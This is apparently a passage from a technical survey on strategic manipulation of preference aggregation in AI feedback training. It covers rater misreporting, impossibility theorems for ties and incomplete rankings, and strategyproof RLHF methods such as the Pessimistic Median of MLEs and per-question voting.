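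The developer could give each topic its own weight for caution. Answers about cooking would then not affect the weight for medication, but the developer would need more data because answers about one topic would provide no information about another.

### What one comparison reveals, and what a second one adds

If the developer asks each rater for only one comparison, the answers can reveal what raters want on average but not how they differ. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove this for raters whose utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. They assume that the developer can find pairs of responses that differ in any combination of features. Let θ be a rater's list of weights and q the difference in features between two responses, so that the rater prefers the first response if θ · q is positive. If q is drawn evenly from all directions,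 then

E[q · 1{θ · q ≥ 0}] = c · θ,

where the indicator 1{…} is 1 when the rater prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and c is a positive constant that is the same for every rater. The differences a rater favours therefore point, on average, in the direction of that rater's weights. Averaging over all raters gives the population's average weights, which are enough to find the response with the highest average utility.

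This result depends on assuming that all raters have equally strong preferences. Ge and colleagues give every weight vector the same length, and their main results assume that answers contain no random error. Halpern and colleagues explain that without such assumptions, win rates may not show which of two responses has the higher average utility. Suppose answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If all raters value a above b by 0.34, a wins about 59% of comparisons. If 80% of raters value a above b by 1 and the other 20% value b above a by 6, a still wins about 59%, but b is better on average by 0.4.

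The developer may also want to know how much raters differ, especially when choosing a set. Suppose half the raters want direct answers and half cautious ones, with equal strength. In another population, half want formal answers and half informal ones. In Ge and colleagues' model, every comparison in both populations splits 50–50. A set with one direct and one cautious answer would give everyone in the first population something they like, but it would do nothing for the second. With only one comparison per rater, the developer can't tell which set to offer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit for standard methods that fit a model by minimising its total error. Without information about who gave which answer, these methods can't reliably estimate how much reward differences vary between raters.

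The developer can solve this problem by showing each rater two pairs of answers that both differ in caution. In the first population, a rater who picks the direct answer once will almost always do so again, while in the second, a rater's two choices are unrelated. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. One graded comparison per rater, which records whether a preference exceeds a set threshold, is also enough for almost every threshold.

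The second question can also be a repeat of the first. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that repeats separate lasting disagreement from random variation. Suppose 70% of answers favour a, so that two different raters disagree 42% of the time. If raters never change their answer when asked again, they hold two fixed views. If they also contradict themselves 42% of the time, they all have the same 70–30 leaning. With anonymous single answers, the developer can't distinguish these cases, so can't tell whether the minority's answer represents anyone's settled view.

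Repeating the same comparison can fail to reveal how a population ranks responses by average utility. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations with opposite rankings that give the same pattern of answers over a given number of repeats. Ge and colleagues learn more from a second question because they ask about different pairs and assume that the same weights explain every answer.

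All of these methods treat answers as sincere, apart from random error. A rater who always ranks a below c for strategic reasons gives the same answers as someone who truly prefers c, so repeating the question would make the lie look like lasting disagreement. Graded comparisons can also give raters a reason to exaggerate. Suppose two raters slightly prefer a, one slightly prefers b, and the developer counts strong preferences twice. If everyone answers honestly, a gets two points and b gets one. If the third rater claims a strong preference, the responses tie and b joins the set. In a plain majority vote between the same two responses, that rater would gain nothing by misreporting.

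## What changes when raters have no full ranking to report?

Until now, most of the raters have had a full ranking in mind, even when the developer asked for less, but real raters may not have one. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compared two responses on a five-point scale that included the option "about the same". A rater might choose this option out of indifference, because the two responses seem equally good. Another might find them incomparable, perhaps because one is more accurate, the other is kinder, and the rater has no view on how to weigh accuracy against kindness. A third might have no settled view and answer differently next week.

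A small improvement can distinguish indifference from incomparability. If a rater is indifferent between a and b, correcting a typo in a should make the rater prefer it to b. If the rater can't compare the two, the corrected version may still be incomparable to b. Pini, Rossi and colleagues, in *Aggregating Partially Ordered Preferences*, note that indifference is transitive but incomparability generally isn't. A rater can be unable to compare b with either version of a and still prefer the corrected version to the original. If the developer records "I can't compare these" as a tie, the recorded answers will contradict each other.

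### Ties in rankings

Duggan and Schwartz assume strict rankings. If raters can also be indifferent (written a∼b), a slightly weaker version of their result holds. Suppose there are at least three responses, each can be the sole output, and neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate the rule. Then there is a rater who always has at least one of their tied favourites in the output. This follows from the version for strict rankings:

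1. Every response x can be the sole output even when all rankings are strict. Start from a profile with the output {x}, and let the raters switch one at a time to strict rankings with x first. If a switch changed the output, a pessimist who truly held the new ranking would gain by switching back.
2. The original theorem therefore applies to strict rankings, so some rater is a nominator whenever all rankings are strict.
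3. Suppose this rater has several tied favourites and none of them is in the output. Let the rater submit a strict ranking with one of them, t, in first place. Response t must stay out, or an optimist would gain. Now let the other raters switch one at a time to strict rankings with t last. If t entered the output, a pessimist who truly held the new ranking would gain by switching back, so t still stays out. But every ranking is now strict and the nominator's favourite is missing, which is a contradiction.

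Ties give the developer slightly more choice over which responses to include. If a rater likes a and d equally, the set needs only one of them. But if the rule treats all raters alike, a single rater whose only favourite is the harmful response h still gets it into the set.

### Stronger impossibilities

Raters who consider some responses tied can also report preferences they don't hold. One response dominates another if every rater finds it at least as good and some rater finds it better. Suppose rater 1 holds a≻b∼c and rater 2 holds b∼c≻a. The Pareto rule returns {a, b, c}, because no response dominates another. If rater 1 claims to prefer b to c, b dominates c and the output shrinks to {a, b}.

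This is a Fishburn gain, the kind relevant to raters who expect someone with a fixed but unknown ranking to pick from the set. A product team that ranks c≻a≻b would pick c from the full set but a from the smaller one. If the team has any other ranking, the lie leaves rater 1 no worse off. The Pareto rule prevents Fishburn gains when rankings are strict, but not when they contain ties.

*Voting with Ties* (Brandt, Saile and Stricker, 2018) proves that with at least three responses and three raters, every rule that treats raters alike and never returns a dominated response lets some rater make a Fishburn gain by misreporting. The result also holds when the developer breaks ties by a lottery with equal odds.

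If the rule must treat all responses alike too, two raters are enough, and the proof needs only three profiles.

| Profile | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a≻b≻c | b≻a≻c | {a, b} |
| 2 | a≻b≻c | b∼c≻a | {a, b} |
| 3 | a≻b∼c | b∼c≻a | None |

In profile 1, a and b are symmetric and both dominate c, so the output is {a, b}. In profile 2, b dominates c, so the output must be {a}, {b} or {a, b}. If the output in profile 2 were {a}, rater 2 could get {a, b} by submitting their ranking from profile 1. If it were {b}, rater 2 in profile 1 could get {b} by submitting their ranking from profile 2.

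In profile 3, b and c are symmetric, so the output contains both or neither. If it contains both, rater 1 can get {a, b} by claiming to prefer b to c. If it contains neither, it is {a}, and rater 1 in profile 2 can get {a} by claiming to be indifferent between b and c. So in every case, some rater gains by lying. The only gain in this proof that isn't also a Kelly gain is the move from {a, b, c} to {a, b}. The Pareto rule returns {a, b, c} in profile 3, and Brandt and colleagues prove that it never allows a Kelly gain, even with ties.

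The general proof is much longer and compares 21 profiles. Brandt and colleagues showed that no proof of this form could use fewer than 19. They found the proof with a SAT solver, the kind of program Peters used for slates, and then checked their proof with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

### Majority margins are not enough

A second theorem by Brandt and colleagues matters more for comparison data because it applies even to the most cautious raters. If there are at least three responses and three raters, and a rule depends only on the majority margins and never returns a dominated response, then some rater can make a Kelly gain by misreporting.

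| Profile | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Why b is in the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a≻b≻c | c≻a≻b | b≻c≻a | The positions are symmetrical, so we can call one of the winners b |
| 2 | a≻b≻c | c≻a≻b | b≻a∼c | Otherwise rater 3 would gain by reporting b≻c≻a |
| 3 | a≻b≻c | a∼c≻b | b≻c≻a | The margins are the same as in profile 2 |
| 4 | a≻b≻c | a≻c≻b | b≻c≻a | Otherwise rater 2 in profile 3 would gain by reporting a≻c≻b |
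| 5 | a≻b≻c | a∼b∼c | a∼b∼c | The margins are the same as in profile 4 |

In profile 5, however, a dominates b, so b can't be in the output. Adding raters who are indifferent between all responses doesn't change any margin, so the argument also covers larger groups.

When rankings are strict, the uncovered set and the bipartisan set satisfy all these conditions. The theorem shows that any extension of them to rankings with ties violates at least one. Margins don't distinguish two raters who disagree from two who are indifferent. If a leads b by one vote among three raters, the vote may have been two to one, or one to zero with two raters indifferent. The theorem doesn't rule out the Pareto rule because that rule uses this information. A developer who scores a tie as half a win for each response discards it.

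Both theorems depend on the rule excluding every dominated response. Brandt and colleagues show that if the rule only has to exclude responses that *every* rater strictly likes less than some alternative, returning all the raters' favourites, including tied ones, prevents even Fishburn gains. This weaker requirement is reasonable for a set of acceptable responses, because if 999 raters like a and b equally and one slightly prefers a, there is little reason to call b unacceptable. The requirement is less reasonable when somebody will pick a single response, since picking b would disappoint one rater without benefiting anyone.

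### Raters who only sort good from bad

Greater indifference helps the developer if each rater considers every response either good or bad and doesn't distinguish within the two groups. A rater who only checks whether an answer is factually correct might do this. Neither impossibility result then holds, because approval voting meets all the conditions of both.

Suppose the response with the most approvals wins, and the developer breaks ties in a fixed order. This is the approval slate described earlier, with only one place. If a lie makes a good response win, that response beats every bad one, either on approvals or on the tie-break. Switching to the honest report can't take an approval from a good response or give one to a bad response, so a good response still wins. The rater is just as happy with either outcome, and so never gains by lying.

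A rater can't gain by lying either if approval voting returns every response tied for first place. If honest voting returns only good responses, the rater can't do better. Otherwise, at least one bad response is in first place. A lie can't raise a good response or lower a bad one, so it can't bring a good response into the set, and it can remove a bad one only by leaving nothing but bad responses. The rule also uses only margins, because response a's margin over response b is a's number of approvals minus b's.

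As with slates, approval voting can leave a large minority with nothing it likes. Sampling the answer doesn't resolve the conflict between strategyproofness and proportionality, because even for these raters, no lottery rule that treats all raters equally and all responses equally can be strategyproof and efficient while giving groups influence in proportion to their size.

The guarantee no longer holds once a rater has three levels of preference. Suppose one of five raters considers response a good, b tolerable and c bad. The developer must tell raters whether to approve tolerable responses, and either instruction can give this rater a reason to disobey.

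| Instruction | Approvals from the other four raters | Output if the rater complies | Output if the rater doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve good and tolerable responses | a: 2, b: 2, c: 1 | {a, b} | {a}, by approving only a |
| Approve only good responses | a: 0, b: 2, c: 2 | {b, c} | {b}, by approving a and b |

Both changes are Kelly gains. If the output must be a single response, replacing approval voting with another rule doesn't help. With three responses, three levels can express any strict ranking, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies again.

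### Responses a rater can't compare

Some raters can't compare every pair of responses. If a rater can't compare a response in the new set with one in the old set, the change can't be a Kelly gain, so the rater isn't certain to benefit. The developer may also want to guard against possible gains. Kruger and Terzopoulou (2020), in *Strategic Manipulation with Incomplete Preferences*, count a change as a possible gain if some response in the new set is better than some response in the old one, unless both responses belong to both sets. This test is so broad that, for a rater who prefers a to b and b to c, moving from {b} to {a, c} and moving back both count as possible gains.

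Kruger and Terzopoulou distinguish three ways to misreport incomplete preferences. A rater can flip a comparison, omit one they hold, or add one they don't hold. The five-rater example shows how much omitting and adding can matter. Suppose a response earns one point each time a rater reports preferring it to another response. For full rankings, this is the Borda rule. As before, three raters hold a≻b≻c and one holds b≻a≻c, but the fifth rater's preferences now vary.

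| Fifth rater's true preferences | Report | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b≻a≻c | Honest | 8 | 7 | 0 | {a} |
| b≻a≻c | Omits a≻c | 7 | 7 | 0 | {a, b} |
| b≻a, with c incomparable to both | Honest | 7 | 6 | 0 | {a} |
| b≻a, with c incomparable to both | Adds b≻c | 7 | 7 | 0 | {a, b} |
| a≻c and b≻c, with a and b incomparable | Honest | 8 | 6 | 0 | {a} |
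| a≻c and b≻c, with a and b incomparable | Claims b≻c≻a | 7 | 7 | 1 | {a, b} |

The first rater gets the same result as by burying a beneath c, but without saying anything false. The second reports an invented preference that nobody could show to be false, because it contradicts nothing else this rater believes. The third can also change the output to {a, b}, but the gap in their ranking removes the incentive, since they consider b neither better nor worse than a.

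Whether a report is harmless or a manipulation can also depend on why a comparison is missing. In *Computing possible and necessary winners from incomplete partially-ordered preferences*, Pini and colleagues distinguish comparisons the developer is still collecting from responses that are truly incomparable. If the third rater hasn't compared a and b yet, and would prefer b after thinking about it, then {a, b} is an improvement after all, and the report is a manipulation.

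Changing the scores can stop raters from gaining by omitting comparisons. Under what Kruger and Terzopoulou call cumulative scoring, a response that beats nothing scores 0, and any other response scores one plus the total score of the responses it beats. The first rater's honest report still gives b 2 points and a 1 point. Omitting a≻c gives b 1 point and a none, so b's lead in this report stays at one point and the output stays {a}. Kruger and Terzopoulou prove that cumulative scoring rules out even possible gains from omission. The second rater can still get {a, b} by adding b≻c and c≻a, which raises b's lead over a in that report from one point to two.

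Among rules that add up points in this way and treat all responses alike, only the rule that always returns every response prevents both omission and addition, or both omission and flipping. Kruger and Terzopoulou prove this even when a lie counts as a gain only if it replaces a sole winner with another sole winner that the rater prefers. They do allow several raters with the same preferences to lie together, as one person with several accounts could.

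### Do gaps avoid the impossibility theorems?

Allowing gaps in rankings doesn't by itself prevent manipulation, because a rule that accepts incomplete preferences usually has to accept complete ones too. If each of three or more responses is the sole output for some profile of full rankings, the Duggan–Schwartz theorem applies to those profiles. Gaps help only if the developer can exclude enough full rankings in advance, and even that may not be enough. Reffgen (2011), in *Generalizing the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, proves that the single-winner theorem still holds for a certain class of partial preferences. But Endriss, Pini and colleagues, in *Preference Aggregation over Restricted Ballot Languages*, find that strategyproof rules are sometimes possible because raters can't compare some responses and must report in a different format from the one their preferences take.

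Pini and colleagues prove a general impossibility result for strict preferences that may leave some pairs of responses unranked. It applies when there are at least two raters and three responses, and each response can be the sole output. If the rule is strategyproof by their definition, then there is one rater for whom the output always includes a top response, meaning one to which that rater prefers no other. This rater acts as a nominator but may have several top responses, since incomparable ones can share the top of the order.

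The result depends on an unusually strict definition of strategyproofness. When one rater changes their report, Pini and colleagues require that:

- every response that leaves the output is better than, or incomparable to, every response that stays
- every response that enters is worse than at least one member of the old output and better than none of them

Suppose a rater finds b and c incomparable, and a false report changes the output from {c} to {b, c}. This counts as a manipulation because b isn't worse than c, although the rater doesn't prefer the new set. The definition is also strict for full rankings. If a rater holds a≻b≻c, changing {a, c} to {b, c} counts as a manipulation because b is better than c, even though the output no longer includes a, the rater's favourite. The rule that returns every rater's favourite allows this change, so it fails this test but passes the Duggan–Schwartz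 test.

The first version of the theorem, in *Strategic voting when aggregating partially ordered preferences* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2006), counts some cases as manipulation that the later version doesn't. In the paper's example, a rater who finds a, b and c all incomparable reports c≻a≻b, which changes the output from {a, b, c} to {b, c}. This is manipulation under the 2006 definition because a drops out even though the report moves it above b. It isn't manipulation under the later definition, which seems right, since the rater has no preference that the change could satisfy. A developer who only wants to prevent real gains therefore can't conclude much from either version. The Duggan–Schwartz theorem, applied to raters with full rankings, is a firmer basis for expecting manipulation.

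### Raters without a settled view

Hesitation seems to be common when choices are morally difficult. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes several studies of how people decide which patient should receive a kidney, and reports that disagreement and hesitation were pervasive even in controlled experiments. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) draws on philosophical work about moral dilemmas, including Ruth Chang's idea of parity, in which two options are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal.

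Ordinary feedback is unstable too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of the 75 repeats. When they had originally called one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%), which is hard to distinguish from chance with so few cases. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons where the participant had called one response much better.

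*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) checked existing datasets for inconsistency by finding pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had rated. It counted two scores as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language models, gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs. In another dataset, PluriHarms, the figure was about a third. Some of these conflicts may reflect real differences between the prompts, but the results suggest that inconsistency isn't confined to a few careless annotators.

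Such inconsistency makes it harder to say what a misreport is. To manipulate, a rater must have a true view that differs from the report and must truly prefer the outcome the report produces. A rater who is merely uncertain can meet both conditions. Suppose a rater is sure that a is worth 0.5, and thinks b has a 70% chance of being worth 1 and a 30% chance of being worth 0. The expected value of b is then 0.7, so the rater prefers b if they maximise expected utility. Reporting a≻b to influence the outcome would then be a misreport in the usual sense, and a strategyproof rule would protect against it.

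If a rater's view changes, each report has to be judged against what the rater thought when submitting it. A rater who prefers a on Monday and b on Thursday can truthfully report both. Strategyproofness ensures that Monday's honest report was the best one for Monday's preferences, but by Thursday the rater may wish they had submitted something else.

The hardest case is a rater who has no view about some comparisons but cares about the result. The second rater in the table prefers b to a but can't place c, so if the form requires a full ranking, they have to invent a position for c. The rankings c≻b≻a, b≻c≻a and b≻a≻c all agree with the rater's one preference, so none is more honest than the others. Under the Borda rule, the first and third produce {a}, while b≻c≻a produces {a, b}. The rater can choose the ranking that gives the result they prefer without contradicting anything they believe.

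An option such as "I can't compare these" would let this rater answer honestly. But the developer can't check whether someone who selects it really has no view, and the first rater in the table gains by pretending not to have one. Training only on strong preferences would filter out many unstable answers, but it would also encourage raters with mild preferences to exaggerate them so that their answers count.

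## How manipulable are the training methods, and do raters manipulate them?

Most of the theorems so far concern voting rules. Several recent papers model AI training directly, with raters who choose their answers to steer the finished model. They find that existing methods can reward raters for exaggerating. The methods that remove this incentive mostly do so by ignoring how strongly people feel.

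### Raters who answer as somebody else would

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies k raters who each compare n pairs of responses chosen in advance. Each response has a list of numerical features, and a rater's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. Honest raters choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so if one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, they pick it about 73% of the time. A strategic rater answers as if they had different weights. A training method is strategyproof if doing this never raises the rater's expected reward from the trained model, whatever data the other raters supply.

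In this model, the strength of a preference shows only in how consistently a rater answers, so a rater who picks the better response every time appears to care a great deal about the difference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate two methods designed for people who disagree. Pessimistic Social Welfare adds up conservative estimates of everyone's rewards and picks the behaviour with the highest total. MaxMin-RLHF picks the behaviour that is best for the worst-off rater. The table gives their example for the first method, which assumes unlimited data. Response x has 0.5 units of detail and 0.5 of caution, while response y has 0.75 of detail and no caution. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about caution.

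| | Reward for x | Reward for y |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rater 1, pretending to dislike caution | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after the lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

By pretending to dislike caution, rater 1 changes the model's answer from x to y and raises their own true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Rater 1 already preferred y by 0.25, and the lie makes that preference look three times as strong. In practice, rater 1 picks y over x about 68% of the time instead of 56%.

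### How much harm one rater can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where a single lying rater destroys almost all the value of the model that Pessimistic Social Welfare produces. The method therefore can't be defended in general on the grounds that it could still produce a good model when raters manipulate it.

A numerical version of the case has 11 raters. Ten care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each, and response x scores 0.99 on accuracy. The eleventh cares only about humour. Response y scores 0.1 on humour and 0.995 on a third feature, perhaps formatting, that no rater cares about. If everyone is honest, x has a total reward of 0.99 and y has 0.1. The eleventh rater then claims to care only about formatting, with a weight of 1. This raises the reported total for y to 0.995, above the 0.99 for x, so the model gives y. The true total falls from 0.99 to 0.1, while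 the eleventh rater gains only 0.1.

The example works only if one rater can claim a weight as large as those of the other ten combined. If the developer rescaled everyone's weights to the same size, x would win easily and this lie would fail. But rescaling would erase real differences in how much people care, which a method for maximising total reward is supposed to use.

### What any strategyproof method must lose

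Kleine Buening and colleagues also find that with k raters, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible average reward. In the worst case, it loses at least 80% of that reward with five raters and at least 99.9% with 1,000.

The proof gives every response its own feature, so raters can rank the responses in any order. Each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at almost 1, and everything else at almost 0. If the method never randomises, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships and rules with at most two possible outputs. A dictator's favourite may be everyone else's last choice, even though another response is in every rater's top two. The dictator's favourite then has an average reward of about 1/k, compared with almost 1 for the other response. A rule with only two possible outputs does even worse when all raters agree that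 two other responses are better.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't cover methods that randomise, so the appendix uses Gibbard's theorem about lotteries instead. In this case, every rater has a different favourite but the same second choice, b, which could be any of many candidates. Random dictatorship never returns b, as with the earlier compromise d. Rules restricted to fixed pairs can't favour every candidate at once, so for some choice of b they hardly ever return it. The average reward again falls towards 1/k.

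The appendix's argument has a gap because it treats every one-rater rule in Gibbard's theorem as a dictatorship, but the theorem allows others. For example, the developer could draw a rater and return one of that rater's top two responses with equal odds. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, and it returns b half the time. For rules that use only rankings, the argument is easy to repair by giving each rater a long list of responses worth almost 1, where b is the only response common to all the lists and its position is unpredictable. A one-rater rule then has little chance of returning b. Methods that randomise and also use the strength of preferences would need a separate argument.

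### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The bound assumes that raters may rank the responses in any order. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method for a more restricted setting, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate. It has four steps:

1. For each rater separately, find the feature weights that best explain that rater's comparisons.
2. Draw a margin of error around each estimate, large enough to contain the weights behind the rater's answers with high probability.
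3. For every combination of weights within these margins, take the median weight on each feature across raters.
4. Score each possible model behaviour by the worst of these medians, and pick the behaviour with the highest score.

The guarantees assume that the model can set the average level of each feature independently of the others (the "hyperrectangle assumption"). For example, a very cautious model could be very brief, very long, or anything in between.

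Suppose for now that the method uses the exact reported weights. Three raters put weights of 2, −1 and −3 on caution, so the median is −1 and the model uses as little caution as possible. The first rater wants more caution, but raising the 2 to 200 leaves the median at −1, and reporting a negative weight can't help either. The same reasoning applies to every other feature, and because the model sets each feature separately, a lie about one doesn't affect another.

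With an odd number of raters, the median weight is positive exactly when most of the weights are. The method is then a majority vote on each feature, which resembles the quota rules described earlier for raters who judge each response separately. The hyperrectangle assumption allows each feature to be decided separately, just as the freedom to return any set of responses does for each response. If the decisions are linked in either setting, manipulation can become possible again.

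For example, suppose cautious answers are always long, so the model can only raise or lower both features together.

| | Weight on caution | Weight on length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Rater 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rater 3 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Median of honest reports | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Median if rater 1 claims 2 for length | −1 | 2 | 1 |

When the raters report honestly, the two medians add up to a negative number, so the answers are short and show little caution. If rater 1 exaggerates how much they like length, the answers become long and cautious, which is much better for this rater.

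Real comparisons reveal a rater's weights only approximately, and the method is then only approximately strategyproof. An estimate might have the wrong sign by chance, and a rater can make this less likely by answering more consistently than their true preferences would. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gain from any misreport is at most

C · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where C is a constant, d is the number of features, and κᵢ measures how poorly rater i's comparisons cover the behaviours the model might adopt. Four times as many comparisons per rater roughly halve the bound. Guarantees for training on fixed data usually require good coverage only of the best behaviour. Here the comparisons must cover every behaviour, because a lie could push the model towards any of them.

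Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the resulting model falls short of the best average reward. One part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/k) as the number of raters, k, grows. The other part grows with k√(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons from each rater, so doubling the number of raters requires four times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant. The same bound holds if raters exaggerate in whatever way is always best for them, because they have no reason to reverse the sign of a weight.

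The first part assumes that the median weight approaches the average as more raters join. That is reasonable when weights are spread evenly around their average, but not in general. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it a weight of 4. The average is 1 and the median is −1, however many raters take part, so the method minimises a feature that it should maximise. The Pell Grant example, where a minority needs information that most customers would rather not read, is a similar case. Using the median limits the influence of raters who exaggerate, but also of raters who really do care more.

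### Training as a vote on each question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same weighted sums of features but leaves out the problem of estimating them. Its model answers a stream of two-option questions. The paper measures each person's welfare relative to a model that picks at random.

They summarise everything a model does in a single list of numbers, its impact. Write α for the difference in features between the two options of a question, and θ for the weights that determine the model's choices. The model picks the first option with probability σ(α · θ), and its impact is

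ψ(θ) = E[α · (σ(α · θ) − ½)],

averaged over all the questions it will face. A rater's welfare is the sum of their own weights multiplied by the matching entries of ψ. Suppose the two options always differ by one unit of caution and the model picks the cautious one 70% of the time. The impact is 0.2. A rater with a weight of 3 on caution has a welfare of 0.6, and one with a weight of −1 has a welfare of −0.2.

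The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, which Wojtowicz and colleagues call the impact space. If a developer chooses between models at random, only the average impact matters to anyone. Under a strategyproof method, each rater in effect faces a menu of impacts that depends only on the other raters' reports, and receives their favourite from it. A rater who lies may receive a different impact from the menu but can't add anything to it.

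The description is exact, but a developer can't learn from it how to build the menus. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has found an explicit description of all strategyproof rules for people who maximise expected utility, even for lotteries over a short list of options. They therefore turn to a simpler family of methods that decide each question separately. On each question, a rater's report counts only as a vote for one of two options, and extra votes for an option never make it less likely. Every such method is strategyproof because a rater's total welfare is a sum over questions, and an honest vote on each question can only help. If each question is whether to include a response in the acceptable set, this again gives the quota rules.

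One member of the family picks its answer to each question at random, giving each option a probability equal to its share of the votes. Its average impact is the same as that of a random dictatorship, in which one rater is drawn at random to decide. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model with fixed weights, rather than a separate model for each person, can give every rater the same expected welfare as this draw, exactly or to any desired accuracy. The randomness in the model's answers replaces the random choice of a rater.

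### When ordinary feedback training is strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply this to ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. If the model faces the same mix of questions as it did in training, it gives each person the same expected welfare as a procedure that picks one of each question's raters at random and copies that rater's answer. If raters always pick the option they prefer, so that labels carry only the direction of their preferences, the procedure is a vote on each question and therefore strategyproof.

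This seems to conflict with the five-rater example, where a minority rater gained by ranking a below c even though each label recorded only which response was preferred. In their setting, the example has three raters who hold a≻b≻c and two who hold b≻a≻c, and each pair of responses comes up equally often. The table shows how often the fitted model picks each rater's answer before and after one minority rater lies.

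| Question | Choice with honest labels | Choice after one minority rater picks c over a |
|---|---|---|
| a or b? | b 40% of the time | b 50% of the time |
| a or c? | a 100% of the time | a 90% of the time |
| b or c? | b 100% of the time | b 90% of the time |

The lie helps b against a, as before, but now it also makes the model give c more often. Suppose the rater values b at 1, a at 0.5 and c at 0. The rater gains 0.05 from the first row but loses 0.05 from the second and 0.1 from the third, a net loss of 0.1. The loss is smaller if the rater values a less, but it never disappears as long as they prefer a to c.

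Strong tuning changes this. If the model always picks the option with the higher reward, honest labels make it choose a over b every time. After the lie, a and b have equal rewards, so the model picks b half the time and still never picks c. The rater now gains 0.25. The guarantee therefore covers a model that reproduces the raters' disagreement, but it can fail when tuning makes the model consistently choose an option whose reward is only slightly higher. It is also limited to questions with two options, whereas a deployed language model chooses among countless possible responses.

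### Why the two papers agree

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that existing methods can be manipulated, while Wojtowicz and colleagues describe conditions under which feedback training is strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to what the labels contain. If honest raters answer according to the Bradley–Terry formula, their labels also show how strong their preferences are, so raters benefit from exaggerating.

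Suppose five raters have equal influence, and one of them prefers the first option by 1 unit. If honest, this rater picks it 73% of the time. Picking it every time makes the fitted model choose it about 5 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that exaggerating more always benefits a rater, whatever the others report, so no report is optimal.

Few people would call it lying when a rater always picks the response they prefer, since the usual instructions ask for exactly that. It is a misreport only under the assumption that honest raters answer partly at random. If every rater does this, the labels show which response each rater prefers but not how strongly, and the incentive to exaggerate disappears. People with strong preferences lose out, because their labels no longer distinguish them from people with weak ones.

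Both of the earlier examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues fit this explanation. The rater overstates their preference for y over x, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.25 in the first example and 0.995 instead of 0.1 in the second. If each rater had a single vote between the two responses, neither lie would change the result. In the second example, x would win by ten votes to one.

Both papers also find that making a method strategyproof can lead to much worse outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all the available welfare, even with only two raters. This happens when a few people care intensely about something and most others weakly prefer the opposite.

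### What honesty costs on real preferences

An equal-odds random dictatorship loses less total welfare on real data than in the worst case. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's feature weights from four collections of human choices, then calculated the loss compared with the best possible model. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, so a margin of 0.60 means a typical split of 80 to 20.

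| Choices about | Welfare lost | Majority margin | Accuracy of the estimated weights on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The loss grows as people disagree more. The data on language model responses came from 2,387 annotators. With that many people, the general bound on strategyproof methods would allow a loss of more than 99.9%, so 26% is mild by comparison. It is still a lot to lose if few raters would have lied anyway.

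The figures for self-driving cars deserve less weight, because the estimated preferences predict people's choices only a little better than a coin toss. None of the figures involves strategic raters. The study compares a strategyproof method with an ideal that has access to everyone's true preferences. The table doesn't show how much welfare an unprotected method keeps once people start to exaggerate, which a developer would also want to know.

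### Limiting a group's influence

A developer might accept some manipulation as long as no group can take over the model. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a condition, called population-bounded manipulability. A group consists of all raters with the same favourite response. If a group makes up a share w of the raters, the model must give its favourite with a probability of at most γ₁w + γ₂, however its members change their reports. Here γ₁ is positive and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1, so a group can make its favourite certain only if it includes every rater.

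Random dictatorship meets the strictest version, in which the probability can't exceed w. But a developer who has only pooled comparisons can't run it when there are three or more responses, because the comparisons don't reveal how many people rank each response first. Suppose that in one population, a third of the raters hold a≻b≻c, a third b≻a≻c and a third c≻a≻b, while in a second, two thirds hold a≻b≻c and a third hold c≻b≻a. Both populations give the same results on every pair, although a third of the first ranks b first and nobody in the second does. The random dictatorship that Wojtowicz and colleagues obtain from pooled comparisons avoids the problem because each of their questions has only two options.

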